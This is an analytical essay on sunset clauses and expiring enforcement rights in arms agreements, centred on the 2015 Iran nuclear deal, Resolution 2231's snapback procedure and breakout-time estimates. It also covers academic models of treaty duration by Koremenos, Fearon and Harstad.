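# Sunset clauses and expiring enforcement rights in nonproliferation agreements

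## Limits, inspections and penalties that carry an end date

A sunset clause ends a limit, duty or power on a set date unless someone acts to keep it. Legislators use these clauses in domestic law. The UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* defines one as an expiry date in a bill, used when Parliament should get a second chance to decide on the bill's merits. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018), on British counter-terrorism law, distinguishes clauses that only name a date from those that trigger a review.

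Arms agreements also use sunset clauses, but lapsed arms limits are harder to restore than lapsed laws. A parliament can pass a law again by majority vote, while governments that want to restore an arms limit usually need the consent of the state it restrained. It therefore matters a great deal whether a limit or right lapses or continues by default if the parties do nothing. Under a sunset clause, it lapses. Anyone drafting an international limit on artificial intelligence would also have to choose between these defaults.

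### What can expire

An arms agreement can set end dates for its limits on conduct, its inspection rights and its enforcement rights, and these often end at different times. An enforcement right is a party's power under the agreement to impose a penalty, such as sanctions, when another party breaks it.

Sometimes a limit expires before the power to reimpose it. The United Nations arms embargo on Iran ended in October 2020, but the power to restore earlier UN sanctions, including the embargo, was due to last another five years.

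The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 permanently banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But the treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) allows regular on-site inspections for only 13 years, with a yearly quota that falls from 20 visits to 15 and then to 10. Those inspections stopped in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. After that, each side had to check compliance mainly with satellites and other remote sensors.

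The right to punish violations can also expire before the limit it enforces. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the special power to bring back UN sanctions was due to end in October 2025, more than five years before Iran's cap on uranium enrichment was due to expire in January 2031. During those years, the United States and the European Union could still have used their own sanctions, and the Security Council could have voted for new ones if no permanent member vetoed them.

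### The 2015 deal and Resolution 2231

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. In the text, published in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015), Iran agrees to limit uranium enrichment, rebuild its Arak reactor so that it cannot produce weapons-grade plutonium, and allow closer monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions on Iranian oil, banking, shipping and much else. Iran cut its centrifuges from 19,000 to 6,100, according to The Straits Times' *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026).

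The main limits lasted eight, ten or fifteen years and some monitoring lasted longer, but Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. After the extra restrictions that applied only to Iran lapsed, it would still have had duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it ratified in 1970, and under its permanent inspection agreement with the IAEA.

The JCPOA calls Iran's nuclear steps "voluntary measures". The deal got its legal force from the UN Security Council, which endorsed it unanimously on 20 July 2015 in Resolution 2231. Murray McCully, the New Zealand minister who chaired the meeting, said that adoption extended the deal's obligations across the wider UN membership, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Under paragraph 8 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution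 2231* (2015), every provision of the resolution ends ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, when the Council also drops the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. Adoption Day was 18 October 2015, so Termination Day was 18 October 2025.

The resolution's ten years ran from Adoption Day, but most of the nuclear limits ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps and sanctions were lifted. A ten-year nuclear limit therefore ended three months after the resolution did. The two dates are often confused. Even The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* gives the resolution's expiry as January 2026, three months too late.

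The deal did not last its full term. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. From July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the agreed limits, and Iran went on to enrich uranium far beyond them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) triggered the return of UN sanctions in August 2025, seven weeks before Termination Day. China, Iran and Russia reject the sanctions' return and hold that the resolution expired on schedule. The Congressional Research Service report *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) traces this dispute through Security Council meetings as late as March 2026.

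By then the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The June 2026 memorandum meant to halt the fighting set a 60-day deadline for a nuclear agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). In early November Washington was still reviewing an Iranian proposal, a senior Iranian official said in Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Days later Iran's security chief repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

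### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is about one percent heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes the usual method, in which operators feed uranium in gas form into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier isotope drifts to the outer edge, and the machine separates a slightly richer stream from a poorer one. Operators connect the machines in long chains to reach the level they want. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent.

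Enrichment percentages make reactor fuel look much further from a bomb than it is. About 70 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade goes into enriching natural uranium to 5 percent, according to NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019). Counting atoms shows roughly why. For every seven atoms of uranium-235, there are 1,000 uranium atoms in total in natural uranium, 140 at 5 percent enrichment, 35 at 20 percent, and about eight at 90 percent. Most of the unwanted atoms have been removed by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. This is why the JCPOA limited Iran to 3.67 percent enrichment and also capped its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms.

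Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. It depends on the state's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of its enriched uranium stockpile. The negotiators aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year and keep it there for ten years. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council staff, explained that the year was meant to leave time for an international response. By May 2025, long after Iran had broken the limits, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put its breakout time at "probably less than one week". Wolfsthal's explanation and the agency's estimate both come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

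Breakout time does not include the work of turning nuclear material into a working weapon. The one-year estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, though the US government had long thought a secret site more likely. A State Department official conceded that the number had also helped in "selling" the deal politically. Reimposing limits cannot fully restore the earlier breakout time either. State Department officials judged that even a full return to the JCPOA would have left it under a year, because Iran had learned from running better centrifuges in the meantime.

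### Snapback

Security Council sanctions normally need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The powers negotiating with Iran worried that if Iran broke the deal, one of the five would veto new sanctions, as the nonproliferation analyst Kelsey Davenport explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025). They therefore included a procedure called snapback in Resolution 2231, which changed what the Council votes on. Any state in the deal could complain of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions *relief*. If none passed, the old sanctions returned automatically. A complaining state with a permanent seat could thus restore the sanctions alone by vetoing that resolution, and neither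 China nor Russia could use a veto to stop it. Germany, which has no permanent seat, could start the procedure but would have needed an ally's veto or a shortage of votes to finish it. The snapback power was due to expire permanently on Termination Day, along with the rest of the resolution. Under paragraph 9, however, the resolution would not terminate if snapback had already restored the sanctions, so they would have no end date.

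### End dates and their neighbours

An end date is easy to confuse with the other ways negotiators can loosen or leave an agreement. Under a pure end date, a limit lapses on the set day without anyone having to do or prove anything, however the state bound by it has behaved.

A relaxation condition is a stated requirement, other than a date, that must be met before a limit is loosened. In January 2016, for example, the UN Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions on Iran lapsed only when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken a list of specific steps.

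The JCPOA's next major milestone, Transition Day, was set for eight years after Adoption Day or when the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, "whichever is earlier". Good conduct by Iran could bring the date forward, but violations could not delay it, so in practice it was an end date. The UN's missile restrictions lapsed when the day arrived in October 2023, even though Iran was far out of compliance with the deal. European governments kept their own sanctions in place, citing Iran's non-compliance, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) recounts, but they had to deliberately depart from the timetable to do so.

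A review conference is a scheduled meeting where the parties examine how an agreement is working. The JCPOA provided for ministers to hold one every two years and make decisions by consensus. If the ministers don't agree on a change, the terms stay in force, whereas terms under a sunset clause expire unless the parties agree to extend them.

A party that uses a right of withdrawal leaves by its own decision, and has to announce it, give reasons and take the blame. Under the INF Treaty, either side could leave on six months' notice if it named the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its supreme interests. Provisions with an end date expire without any government having to do this, which is part of why end dates are both appealing and dangerous.

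The opposite of a sunset clause is a survival clause, which keeps certain duties or rights in force after the agreement itself has ended.

### Before the date arrives

A state may refuse to sign an agreement that has no end date. Iran, for example, would probably not have signed a text that singled it out permanently. The JCPOA's stated goal was for other countries to eventually treat Iran's nuclear programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons, and Davenport notes that ending the UN's consideration of the issue mattered particularly to Tehran.

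Both sides know the end date from the start, and it changes what they do long before it arrives. The state under the limit can plan what it will build afterwards, or wait for its opponents' power to punish it to expire. The holder of an expiring right faces use-it-or-lose-it pressure, an incentive to invoke the right before it expires even when waiting would otherwise be better. A right must also be invoked early enough to take effect before it expires, so its last usable date falls before the official deadline. Snapback took 30 days to work, so a complaint had to reach the Council by about the middle of September 2025. That August, the E3 had to choose whether to invoke it. Davenport said that if they held back, the mechanism would expire, and new Council pressure on Iran would be unlikely unless Tehran moved openly towards a weapon.

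An expiry date may also discourage regulators from using a power. In a British committee debate on giving regulators new penalties, transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 2* (2007), one speaker warned that regulators might stop issuing penalties as their powers neared expiry, and might see little point in taking up the powers at all. The prediction had no data behind it, but it is plausible because a regulator has to train staff and see cases through before a penalty has any effect, whereas the E3 only had to send a letter.

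## Why governments agree to end dates

Most international agreements have an end date, so the JCPOA was not unusual in having several. The best-known academic explanation, from University of Michigan political scientist Barbara Koremenos, starts from governments' uncertainty when they sign.

### Uncertainty about who will gain

Two governments may both expect to gain from an agreement without knowing how large each one's share will be. Changes in prices, technology or politics after signing may shift most of the benefit to one of them. If the terms are permanent, a cautious government may refuse to sign, or may sign and then break the agreement once it starts losing. A fixed term limits the loss. The losing side can tolerate a few bad years because it knows when they will end and that it can then renegotiate. By then, both sides have seen how the agreement works in practice and can set new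 terms with less guesswork.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, turned this argument into a formal model. The less sure the parties are about the division of gains, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. They want this less when outcomes swing for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because they learn little from watching it and renegotiation is worth less. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she added that governments use finite terms more when they are averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome.

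The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, for example, propped up prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted a flexible system. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that without a limited term the fight over quotas would have been intractable. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent. Each agreement was temporary, but the cooperation lasted about 25 years. Her main arms case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but the states without nuclear weapons did not, and after long bargaining the superpowers settled for a first term of 25 years.

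Koremenos tested the idea more widely on 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published register of treaties. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged what problems each agreement addressed, and a separate group recorded its provisions. The first group rated uncertainty about future gains as high in 60 percent of the agreements. In *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the opening chapter of her book *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that the typical agreement has a finite term. Just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80 percent of the economic ones have finite terms.

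Those shares are a rough guide at best to arms limits. An earlier version of the sample, which Koremenos (2009) describes in a working paper with the same title as the book, had 145 agreements, of which 71 were economic and only 25 concerned security. The "typical" agreement therefore depends a good deal on how many commodity and investment deals the sample includes. But the coders rated uncertainty as high in 68 percent of the security agreements, against 48 percent of the environmental ones, so her reason for end dates plausibly applies to arms limits too. An agreement on AI would easily meet her test for high uncertainty, which is that shocks could substantially change who gains or that it is very unclear how the agreement will work in practice. The sample also leaves out informal agreements, so the JCPOA, with its "voluntary measures", would not have qualified.

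States could also handle this uncertainty by keeping a right to quit. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun 2025) models agreements that either side can leave at any moment, where the parties only gradually learn which of them the deal favours. A party leaves once it is convinced that it is the loser, and the agreement can end earlier or later than would be best for the two sides combined. Under a fixed term, the loser is at least expected to stay until a date that both sides chose before they knew who would lose.

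### Longer deals are worth fighting over

The political scientist James Fearon makes a different argument for short terms, which holds even if both sides know exactly what each possible deal is worth to them. Earlier scholars had held that a long future together helps states cooperate, since each can punish the other's cheating later. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) accepts that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but argues that it also gives both sides more reason to bargain hard over the terms, so they may hold out for years before they reach an agreement.

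Two states could together gain, say, $10 billion a year from a deal, split either 6–4 or 4–6. Each can accept the smaller share today or hold out and hope that the other gives in first.

If the deal ends one year from now, a state that accepts the worse split today, at 4 a year, receives 4 in total. If it holds out for four months and then wins the better split, at 6 a year, it also receives 4 over the remaining eight months. Holding out for longer than four months would therefore leave the state worse off than accepting today, even if it were sure to win. If the deal ends twenty years from now and the yearly amounts are the same, accepting today is worth 80, and the state could hold out for up to six years and eight months without ending up worse off. Discounting future gains at 10 percent a year shortens this to about three and a half years, which is still roughly ten times the limit under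 the one-year deal.

In Fearon's model neither side knows when the other will yield. If they do not settle at once, the average wait for an agreement is

(x − y) / ( r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] )

Here x and y are the yearly values of the two possible deals to the first state, on a scale from 0 to 1. c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one and r is 10 percent, which gives an average wait of one year. If r were 5 percent, the average wait would be two years, and it grows without limit as r approaches zero. Fearon adds that when the gains from cooperation last only for a set time, states settle sooner on average if that time is shorter.

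The result is less secure than the algebra suggests because it assumes that only two deals are possible. If states can propose any split, they may compromise immediately, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for that case. His argument about limited time also concerns gains that themselves run out, as when central banks cooperate to stabilize a currency, whereas the need for an arms limit usually outlasts the treaty. If both sides expect the first split to become the starting point for the next, they may bargain nearly as hard over a one-year deal as over a twenty-year one.

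An announced end date also gives a state little reason to comply just before it, because nobody can punish the state afterwards. If both sides reason backwards from there, cooperation can unravel from the start. Fearon gives this problem little weight because small changes to the model remove it. One such change is to assume that the parties do not know the final date, but arms agreements with a sunset clause state the date in the text.

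### Investment before the next negotiation

Short terms also affect what states build while an agreement is in force. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) models this effect for climate treaties. Countries in the model negotiate caps on emissions, but each decides alone how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has already built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter cap. Countries anticipate this pressure and invest less before each round of talks, which economists call the hold-up problem. In the model, a series of short agreements can leave every country worse off than having no agreement, especially if clean technology is expensive and lasts a long time.

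Under a longer agreement, countries invest properly for most of the term and hold back only as the next negotiation approaches. Harstad proposes making the caps strictest near the end, because a tight cap pushes a country to invest anyway. The best term is longer when technology is more durable and shorter when there is more uncertainty about how tight the caps should be.

Harstad also argues that expiry is a poor way to update an agreement. He would rather keep the old terms in force until the parties agree on new ones, and set the initial caps stricter than anyone expects to need. A country that has invested can comply with a strict cap, so it bargains from a stronger position than a country that hasn't invested and badly needs the others to relax the cap.

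The choice of term can also affect who joins. In the simplest models of climate treaties, at most three countries take part, because the others prefer to let the members pay for emission cuts. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, also let the members choose the length of the treaty. If all the expected members join, they sign a long agreement. If one stays out, the rest may sign a short agreement and invest little while they wait for it to join. The country that stayed out also suffers from the resulting emissions, so the prospect of a short agreement gives it a reason to join a long one. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023), in *Participation and duration of environmental agreements*, found that this breaks down if countries can quickly build clean technology that is cheap enough, because a short agreement then does them little harm.

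These climate models assume that countries are alike, that everyone's emissions harm everyone, and that a country keeps to its cap once it has signed. None of these assumptions fits the JCPOA, whose nuclear limits bound one state. The models' prediction about investment also reverses for arms limits, because wind farms make it cheaper to obey an emissions cap, whereas better centrifuges or missile designs make it more attractive to escape an arms limit. A country gains in climate negotiations by having built little beforehand, but a state whose arms limit is about to lapse gains by having built a lot, because it can threaten to use what it has ready or demand large concessions for giving it up. This is an inference from the climate models, which contain no arms race. Negotiators can block part of the build-up by capping the investment itself, as the JCPOA did with centrifuges, though knowledge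 is much harder to cap.

### Successors and normal status

A government may also agree to an end date because it can sell a temporary sacrifice at home but not a permanent one. The United States disliked cartels but joined the coffee agreement to keep its Latin American neighbours from economic collapse during the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks it quite likely that Washington would have refused an open-ended commitment. Among the 76 agreements in her sample that include the United States, executive agreements were far more often finite than treaties, which, unlike executive agreements, need a two-thirds Senate vote. Koremenos links this to the greater uncertainty of executive agreements. Another possible explanation is that a president who lacks the votes for a treaty finds a limited promise easier to defend.

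A government cannot easily bind its successors, although some governments sign agreements to try. According to the coders' notes in Koremenos's working paper, Mauritius wanted its 1973 investment treaty with France to bind any future regime, so that foreigners would invest. The coders found this kind of motive in 32 percent of the economic agreements and in none of the 25 security agreements.

The successor problem is a weak reason for an end date because a right of withdrawal deals with it more directly. The typical agreement has a withdrawal clause, and Koremenos finds systematic patterns in how much notice these clauses require and how long parties must wait before using them. The JCPOA's end dates did not keep the United States in the agreement, which Trump left before any of the main nuclear limits had expired.

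A state under special restrictions that wants normal status back, as Iran did, has a better case for an end date. Tying the easing of restrictions to a condition would have given Iran less protection than a date. Somebody has to certify that a state has met a condition, and its rivals can dispute the finding or demand more, but no single government can postpone a date written into the text. The other side risks the restrictions ending before it trusts the state.

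### Different end dates for limits, inspections and penalties

These are mostly reasons to end or reopen a limit, and they give much less support for ending inspections on the same day. Koremenos's argument counts against doing so, because the parties are meant to renegotiate using what they have learned, and in an arms agreement they learn much of it from inspectors. When START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2009, American on-site inspections in Russia stopped, and more than a year passed before its successor restored them. The wish for normal status justifies ending inspections that apply to one state alone, but not going below the level that other states accept, which for Iran meant its permanent agreement with the IAEA.

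A penalty should outlast the limit it enforces. Fearon's model includes a detection lag, the time before one state can notice and answer another's cheating. If the power to punish ends on the same day as the limit, a state that cheats shortly before then escapes punishment. Finding and proving a violation can also take far longer than the 30 days that snapback needed.

Under the JCPOA, snapback was due to end five years before the enrichment cap. Iran's wish for normal status partly explains this order, because a state that had kept its word for ten years would resent still being exposed to snapback. Iran would also have demanded more in return for signing if snapback had no end date. Uncertainty about gains and the difficulty of binding successors do not explain the order. But the early expiry made the cap's last five years less valuable to the other governments, which would by then have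 lost their strongest means of enforcing it.

Harstad's preferred default, in which old terms continue until the parties replace them, would have kept the limit, the inspections and the penalty in force together. It works in his model because every country wants to relax its own strict cap and so has a reason to negotiate. With that default in the JCPOA, the governments that liked the nuclear limits could have made them permanent by refusing to agree to new terms, so Iran had good reason to insist on end dates.

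## The Iran deal's end dates, the case against them and the replies

The JCPOA set separate time limits for dozens of provisions. Those for the UN restrictions ran from Adoption Day in October 2015, and those for the nuclear limits ran from Implementation Day in January 2016. The table draws on the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) and the calendar in The Iran Primer. Natanz and Fordow were Iran's two enrichment plants. The IR-1 was the old, slow centrifuge that Iran relied on in 2015, and the IR-6 and IR-8 were much faster models still in development.

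| Term | Date | What ended or was due to end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | October 2020 | UN embargo on most conventional arms trade with Iran; UN travel bans on dozens of Iranians in nuclear, missile and defence work |
| 8 years | October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's ballistic missiles and missile trade; most remaining EU nuclear sanctions |
| 8 to 8½ years | January to July 2024 | Ban on making IR-6s and IR-8s (Iran could then make up to 200 of each a year, without rotors); tighter limits on testing them (up to 30 of each from July) |
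| 10 years | October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including snapback |
| 10 years | January 2026 | Cap of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all IR-1s; ban on completing advanced centrifuges; ban on lasers and other enrichment methods |
| 15 years | January 2031 | 3.67 percent enrichment cap; 300-kilogram stockpile cap; bans on enrichment at Fordow, on extracting plutonium from spent fuel, on new heavy-water reactors and on work with uranium or plutonium metal; daily inspector access to Natanz; fast procedure for access to undeclared sites |
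| 20 years | January 2036 | IAEA monitoring of centrifuge rotors and bellows |
| 25 years | January 2041 | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
| No end date | – | Pledge never to seek nuclear weapons; ban on several kinds of weapon-design work; early notice of new nuclear facilities; ordinary IAEA inspections |

### Monitoring that ended in stages

The IAEA's special inspection rights at the enrichment plants were to end first, with daily access to Natanz stopping in 2031. Monitoring of centrifuge parts was to end in 2036 and monitoring of uranium ore in 2041. This order makes sense as a defence against a secret plant, which would need both centrifuges and uranium. Iran had to give the IAEA a numbered inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning parts of a centrifuge, and allow continuous monitoring of the equipment that makes them. Inspectors could also check that all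 of Iran's ore concentrate went to a declared conversion plant. For years after the enrichment limits ended, a shortfall in either count could still have warned inspectors of a hidden plant.

The procedure for suspicious sites was to lapse in 2031. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a request for access within 14 days, a commission of the deal's eight members had up to seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to carry it out. The commission needed only five votes to decide, and the United States, the E3 and the European Union together had five. Iran, China and Russia therefore could not block a decision, and Iran could not prolong a dispute beyond 24 days. After 2031 the IAEA would have had to rely on its ordinary rights, without that timetable.

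The provisions with no end date varied in strength. The deal banned Iran from ever simulating a nuclear explosive on a computer or developing explosively driven neutron sources, and Iran needed permission to develop certain detonation systems even for other uses. Davenport (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal 'Sunset' Gets Scrutiny*, points out that this stopped Iran from passing off bomb research as conventional weapons work. But the ban on casting and machining uranium or plutonium metal, also needed to make a bomb, lasted only 15 years. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to sites and information, would have become permanent once Iran ratified it, but Iran promised only to seek ratification by October 2023, and its parliament could have refused.

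### How breakout time would have shrunk

Breakout time is a division:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed for one bomb ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year

The stockpile cap meant Iran would have to do most of the enrichment needed for a bomb after deciding to build one, and the centrifuge limits kept that enrichment slow. The centrifuge limits were due to loosen from 2026 and the stockpile cap was due to end in 2031. Breakout time would therefore have fallen first because Iran could enrich faster, and then further because it could start with more enriched uranium.

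The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimates how much a larger uranium stockpile reduces the work needed for a bomb. The Washington think tank started from the US government's judgement that 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gave Iran a breakout time of one year. That is 5,060 machine-years of work, where a machine-year is the work one IR-1 does in a year. For a larger stockpile, the analysts used the time of the interim agreement of November 2013, when Iran ran about 9,000 IR-1s and had more than enough low-enriched uranium for a bomb. Officials put its breakout time then at two to three months. At three months, the work comes to about 2,250 machine-years. A stockpile of roughly 1,800 kilograms therefore cuts the remaining work by more than half, even if Iran adds no centrifuges.

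Capacity would have grown as well. The analysts took the IR-6 to be five times as fast as an IR-1 and the IR-8 to be 17 times as fast. At 200 of each a year from the end of year eight, every year's production would equal another 4,400 IR-1s. Their two main results are a breakout time of about 10 weeks from year 13 and under 3 weeks from year 16. They do not show the sums, but their assumptions reproduce both:

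- Year 13, with the stockpile still capped: 5,060 ÷ (5,060 + 5 × 4,400) = 0.19 years, or about 10 weeks.
- Year 16, with the stockpile cap gone: 2,250 ÷ (5,060 + 8 × 4,400) = 0.056 years, or just under 3 weeks.

These figures probably overstate Iran's speed. They rely on Iranian officials' claim about how fast the IR-8 is, and that claim accounts for more than three-quarters of the added capacity. If the IR-8 were no faster than the IR-6, the same calculation would give about 17 weeks in year 13 and between five and six weeks in year 16. The calculation also assumes that Iran would switch on every new machine as soon as it was made, but the pace depended on a long-term enrichment plan, which was not public. Iran was to file the plan with the IAEA, which would check every year that Iran was following it.

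The stockpile cap mattered more than the public argument about centrifuges suggested. The Bipartisan Policy Center treated a breakout time of four weeks as the danger threshold, because the deal's process for confronting Iranian cheating took about 30 days. If the 300-kilogram cap had stayed in place, Iran would have needed the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges to break out in four weeks, a number it would not have reached until year 22 at the permitted rate of production. Without the cap, it would have reached the four-week threshold in year 16, so extending that one limit would have delayed the danger by about six years.

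In April 2015 President Obama told NPR that in years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero". The State Department said he had misspoken. When NPR asked again in August, he said after 15 years breakout time "shrinks back down to roughly where it is now", by which he meant "a matter of months". According to Michigan Public's *Obama*, an NPR report on the two interviews, opponents of the deal repeated the April answer for months, and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called it "unfortunately" true.

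By the think tank's calculations, Obama's April answer had Iran's breakout time nearing zero a few years too early, and his August answer was too optimistic. The August description of "a matter of months" fits the estimate of ten weeks in year 13 but not the estimate of three weeks in year 16. Obama also spoke as if the one-year margin would last for the full 15 years, when the negotiators had aimed to hold it for only ten.

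### Waiting instead of cheating

The end dates meant that Iran could get close to a bomb without cheating. If it obeyed every rule until January 2031, it could then install as many centrifuges as it liked and enrich uranium to any level, so long as it declared the work and claimed a peaceful purpose. It might be weeks from having the material for a bomb, and other governments would have no violation to punish.

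Netanyahu made this case to the US Congress on 3 March 2015, before the powers had agreed on a framework. He called a decade "a blink of an eye in the life of a nation" and wanted the limits to stay until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbours, its support for terrorism and its threats to annihilate Israel. American lawmakers who opposed the final deal also said that delaying the threat was not enough.

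Brookings' *False flag*, published within days of the speech, calls the uproar "bogus" and replies that end dates are normal. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on US and Russian warheads ran for ten years and START for 15. Even the United Arab Emirates' promise to the United States not to enrich any uranium, which critics held up as a better model, covered only 30 years, and the Emirates could ask to review it at any time.

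These precedents are weaker than they look, because the US–Russian treaties limited two states that already had thousands of nuclear weapons each and were both free to build more when a treaty lapsed. The end of the JCPOA's limits would have allowed a single state without nuclear weapons to move closer to building its first.

The think tank also traces the idea of a sunset for Iran to President George W. Bush's administration. In June 2006 the United States and its partners offered to review Iran's suspension of enrichment once the IAEA confirmed that it had resolved all its outstanding questions and found no undeclared nuclear activity. Their May 2008 offer promised Iran normal treatment "once international confidence" in its programme "is restored". Both offers tied relaxation to a condition rather than a date. Only the interim agreement of 2013 promised normal treatment after Iran had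 carried out a deal "for its full duration". The Bush-era offers show that Washington had long accepted that the restrictions might end one day, but they don't support ending them on a fixed date, which is what the critics objected to.

Defenders of the deal argued more persuasively that Iran would still be bound by the NPT and its permanent inspection agreement after the limits expired, so a dash for a bomb would still be illegal and could still bring sanctions or military action. Obama added that by then Iran's government, or its view of its own interests, might have changed. Brookings did not rely on that hope and conceded that Netanyahu was probably right that ten years is too short for a generational change. It cared more about whether inspectors could verify that Iran was not doing anything it should not.

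Inspectors can only warn governments, though, and a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. With a breakout time of a year, governments could argue, impose sanctions and wait for results, whereas three weeks would have left them little choice but to bomb the plants or accept the outcome. The critics were right about this problem, and permanent inspections do not solve it.

The critics' arguments were weaker on alternatives. Netanyahu's three conditions concerned Iran's foreign policy, which no nuclear inspector could certify, and Brookings says they amounted to demanding regime change. Others wanted to break off the talks and tighten sanctions until Iran gave up enrichment altogether, but Iran had said for years that it would accept only temporary limits. Obama asked why it was a bad deal to extend breakout time from a few months to a year and later return to where things stood.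 A critic could fairly answer that Iran would not return to the same place, because by 2031 it would have better centrifuges, a stronger economy and the other powers' consent. Whether the years in between justified accepting this depended on what else was achievable, which neither side could prove.

### Early relief and fading limits

Critics also complained that Iran would receive most of its benefits at the start, while its own obligations weakened over time. *Annex V* (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service), the part of the deal that sets the order of each side's steps, largely supports this. On Implementation Day, the UN ended its earlier sanctions, the EU repealed most of its economic sanctions, and the United States stopped applying its sanctions to foreign companies that dealt with Iran's banks, oil industry and shipping. The steps left for Transition Day in 2023 and Termination Day in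 2025 were mainly to lift sanctions on missiles and arms, remove named people and companies from sanctions lists, and formally repeal measures already out of use.

But before it got any of this, Iran had to remove its surplus centrifuges and get rid of its surplus uranium. The relief was also easier to undo than it looked, because for the first eight years the United States only waived its sanctions laws and the EU only suspended the decisions underlying many of its own sanctions. If Iran had broken the deal, both could have brought their sanctions back quickly.

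American sanctions relief lasted about 28 months, until May 2018, and Iran stayed within the main limits for more than a year after that. Nobody could take back the money Iran had earned in the meantime, but Iran did not, as critics had feared, collect the full reward and then wait for the limits to expire.

### Research with the end in view

The deal allowed Iran to research better centrifuges and set a schedule for the work. From the start, Iran could test single IR-6s and IR-8s and small groups of them. It could build both models without rotors from the end of year eight, and test groups of up to 30 after eight and a half years. After year ten it could add the rotors and prepare a hall at Natanz for the IR-8. In the deal's preface, Iran calls this a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial programme. By the time the cap on working centrifuges lifted, Iran would have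 tested the replacements and put hundreds of them in storage.

The negotiators tried to let Iran research advanced centrifuges without letting it use them to produce enriched uranium. For ten years, Iran had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium from its IR-6 and IR-8 tests back together, through welded pipes with no point where the enriched uranium could be drawn off. Iran needed the approval of the deal's joint commission to take a completely new model to the prototype stage, and it had to keep finished machines in storage under IAEA monitoring. These rules would have made a build-up slower and much easier to see, but they did nothing about what Iranian engineers learned.

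A complete ban on research would have dealt with the objection. But Iran would have depended for ten more years on the IR-1, a design it had bought from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's network, and would then have had to start research almost from nothing. Iran probably would not have accepted such a ban, or a permanent limit on enrichment.

### Neighbours who plan ahead

If Iran's rivals expect it to have a large lawful programme in 2031, they have reason to start their own programmes well before then. An enrichment industry takes many years to build, so a government that waits until the limits expire will be far behind. On this view, an end date can encourage proliferation while everyone is still complying.

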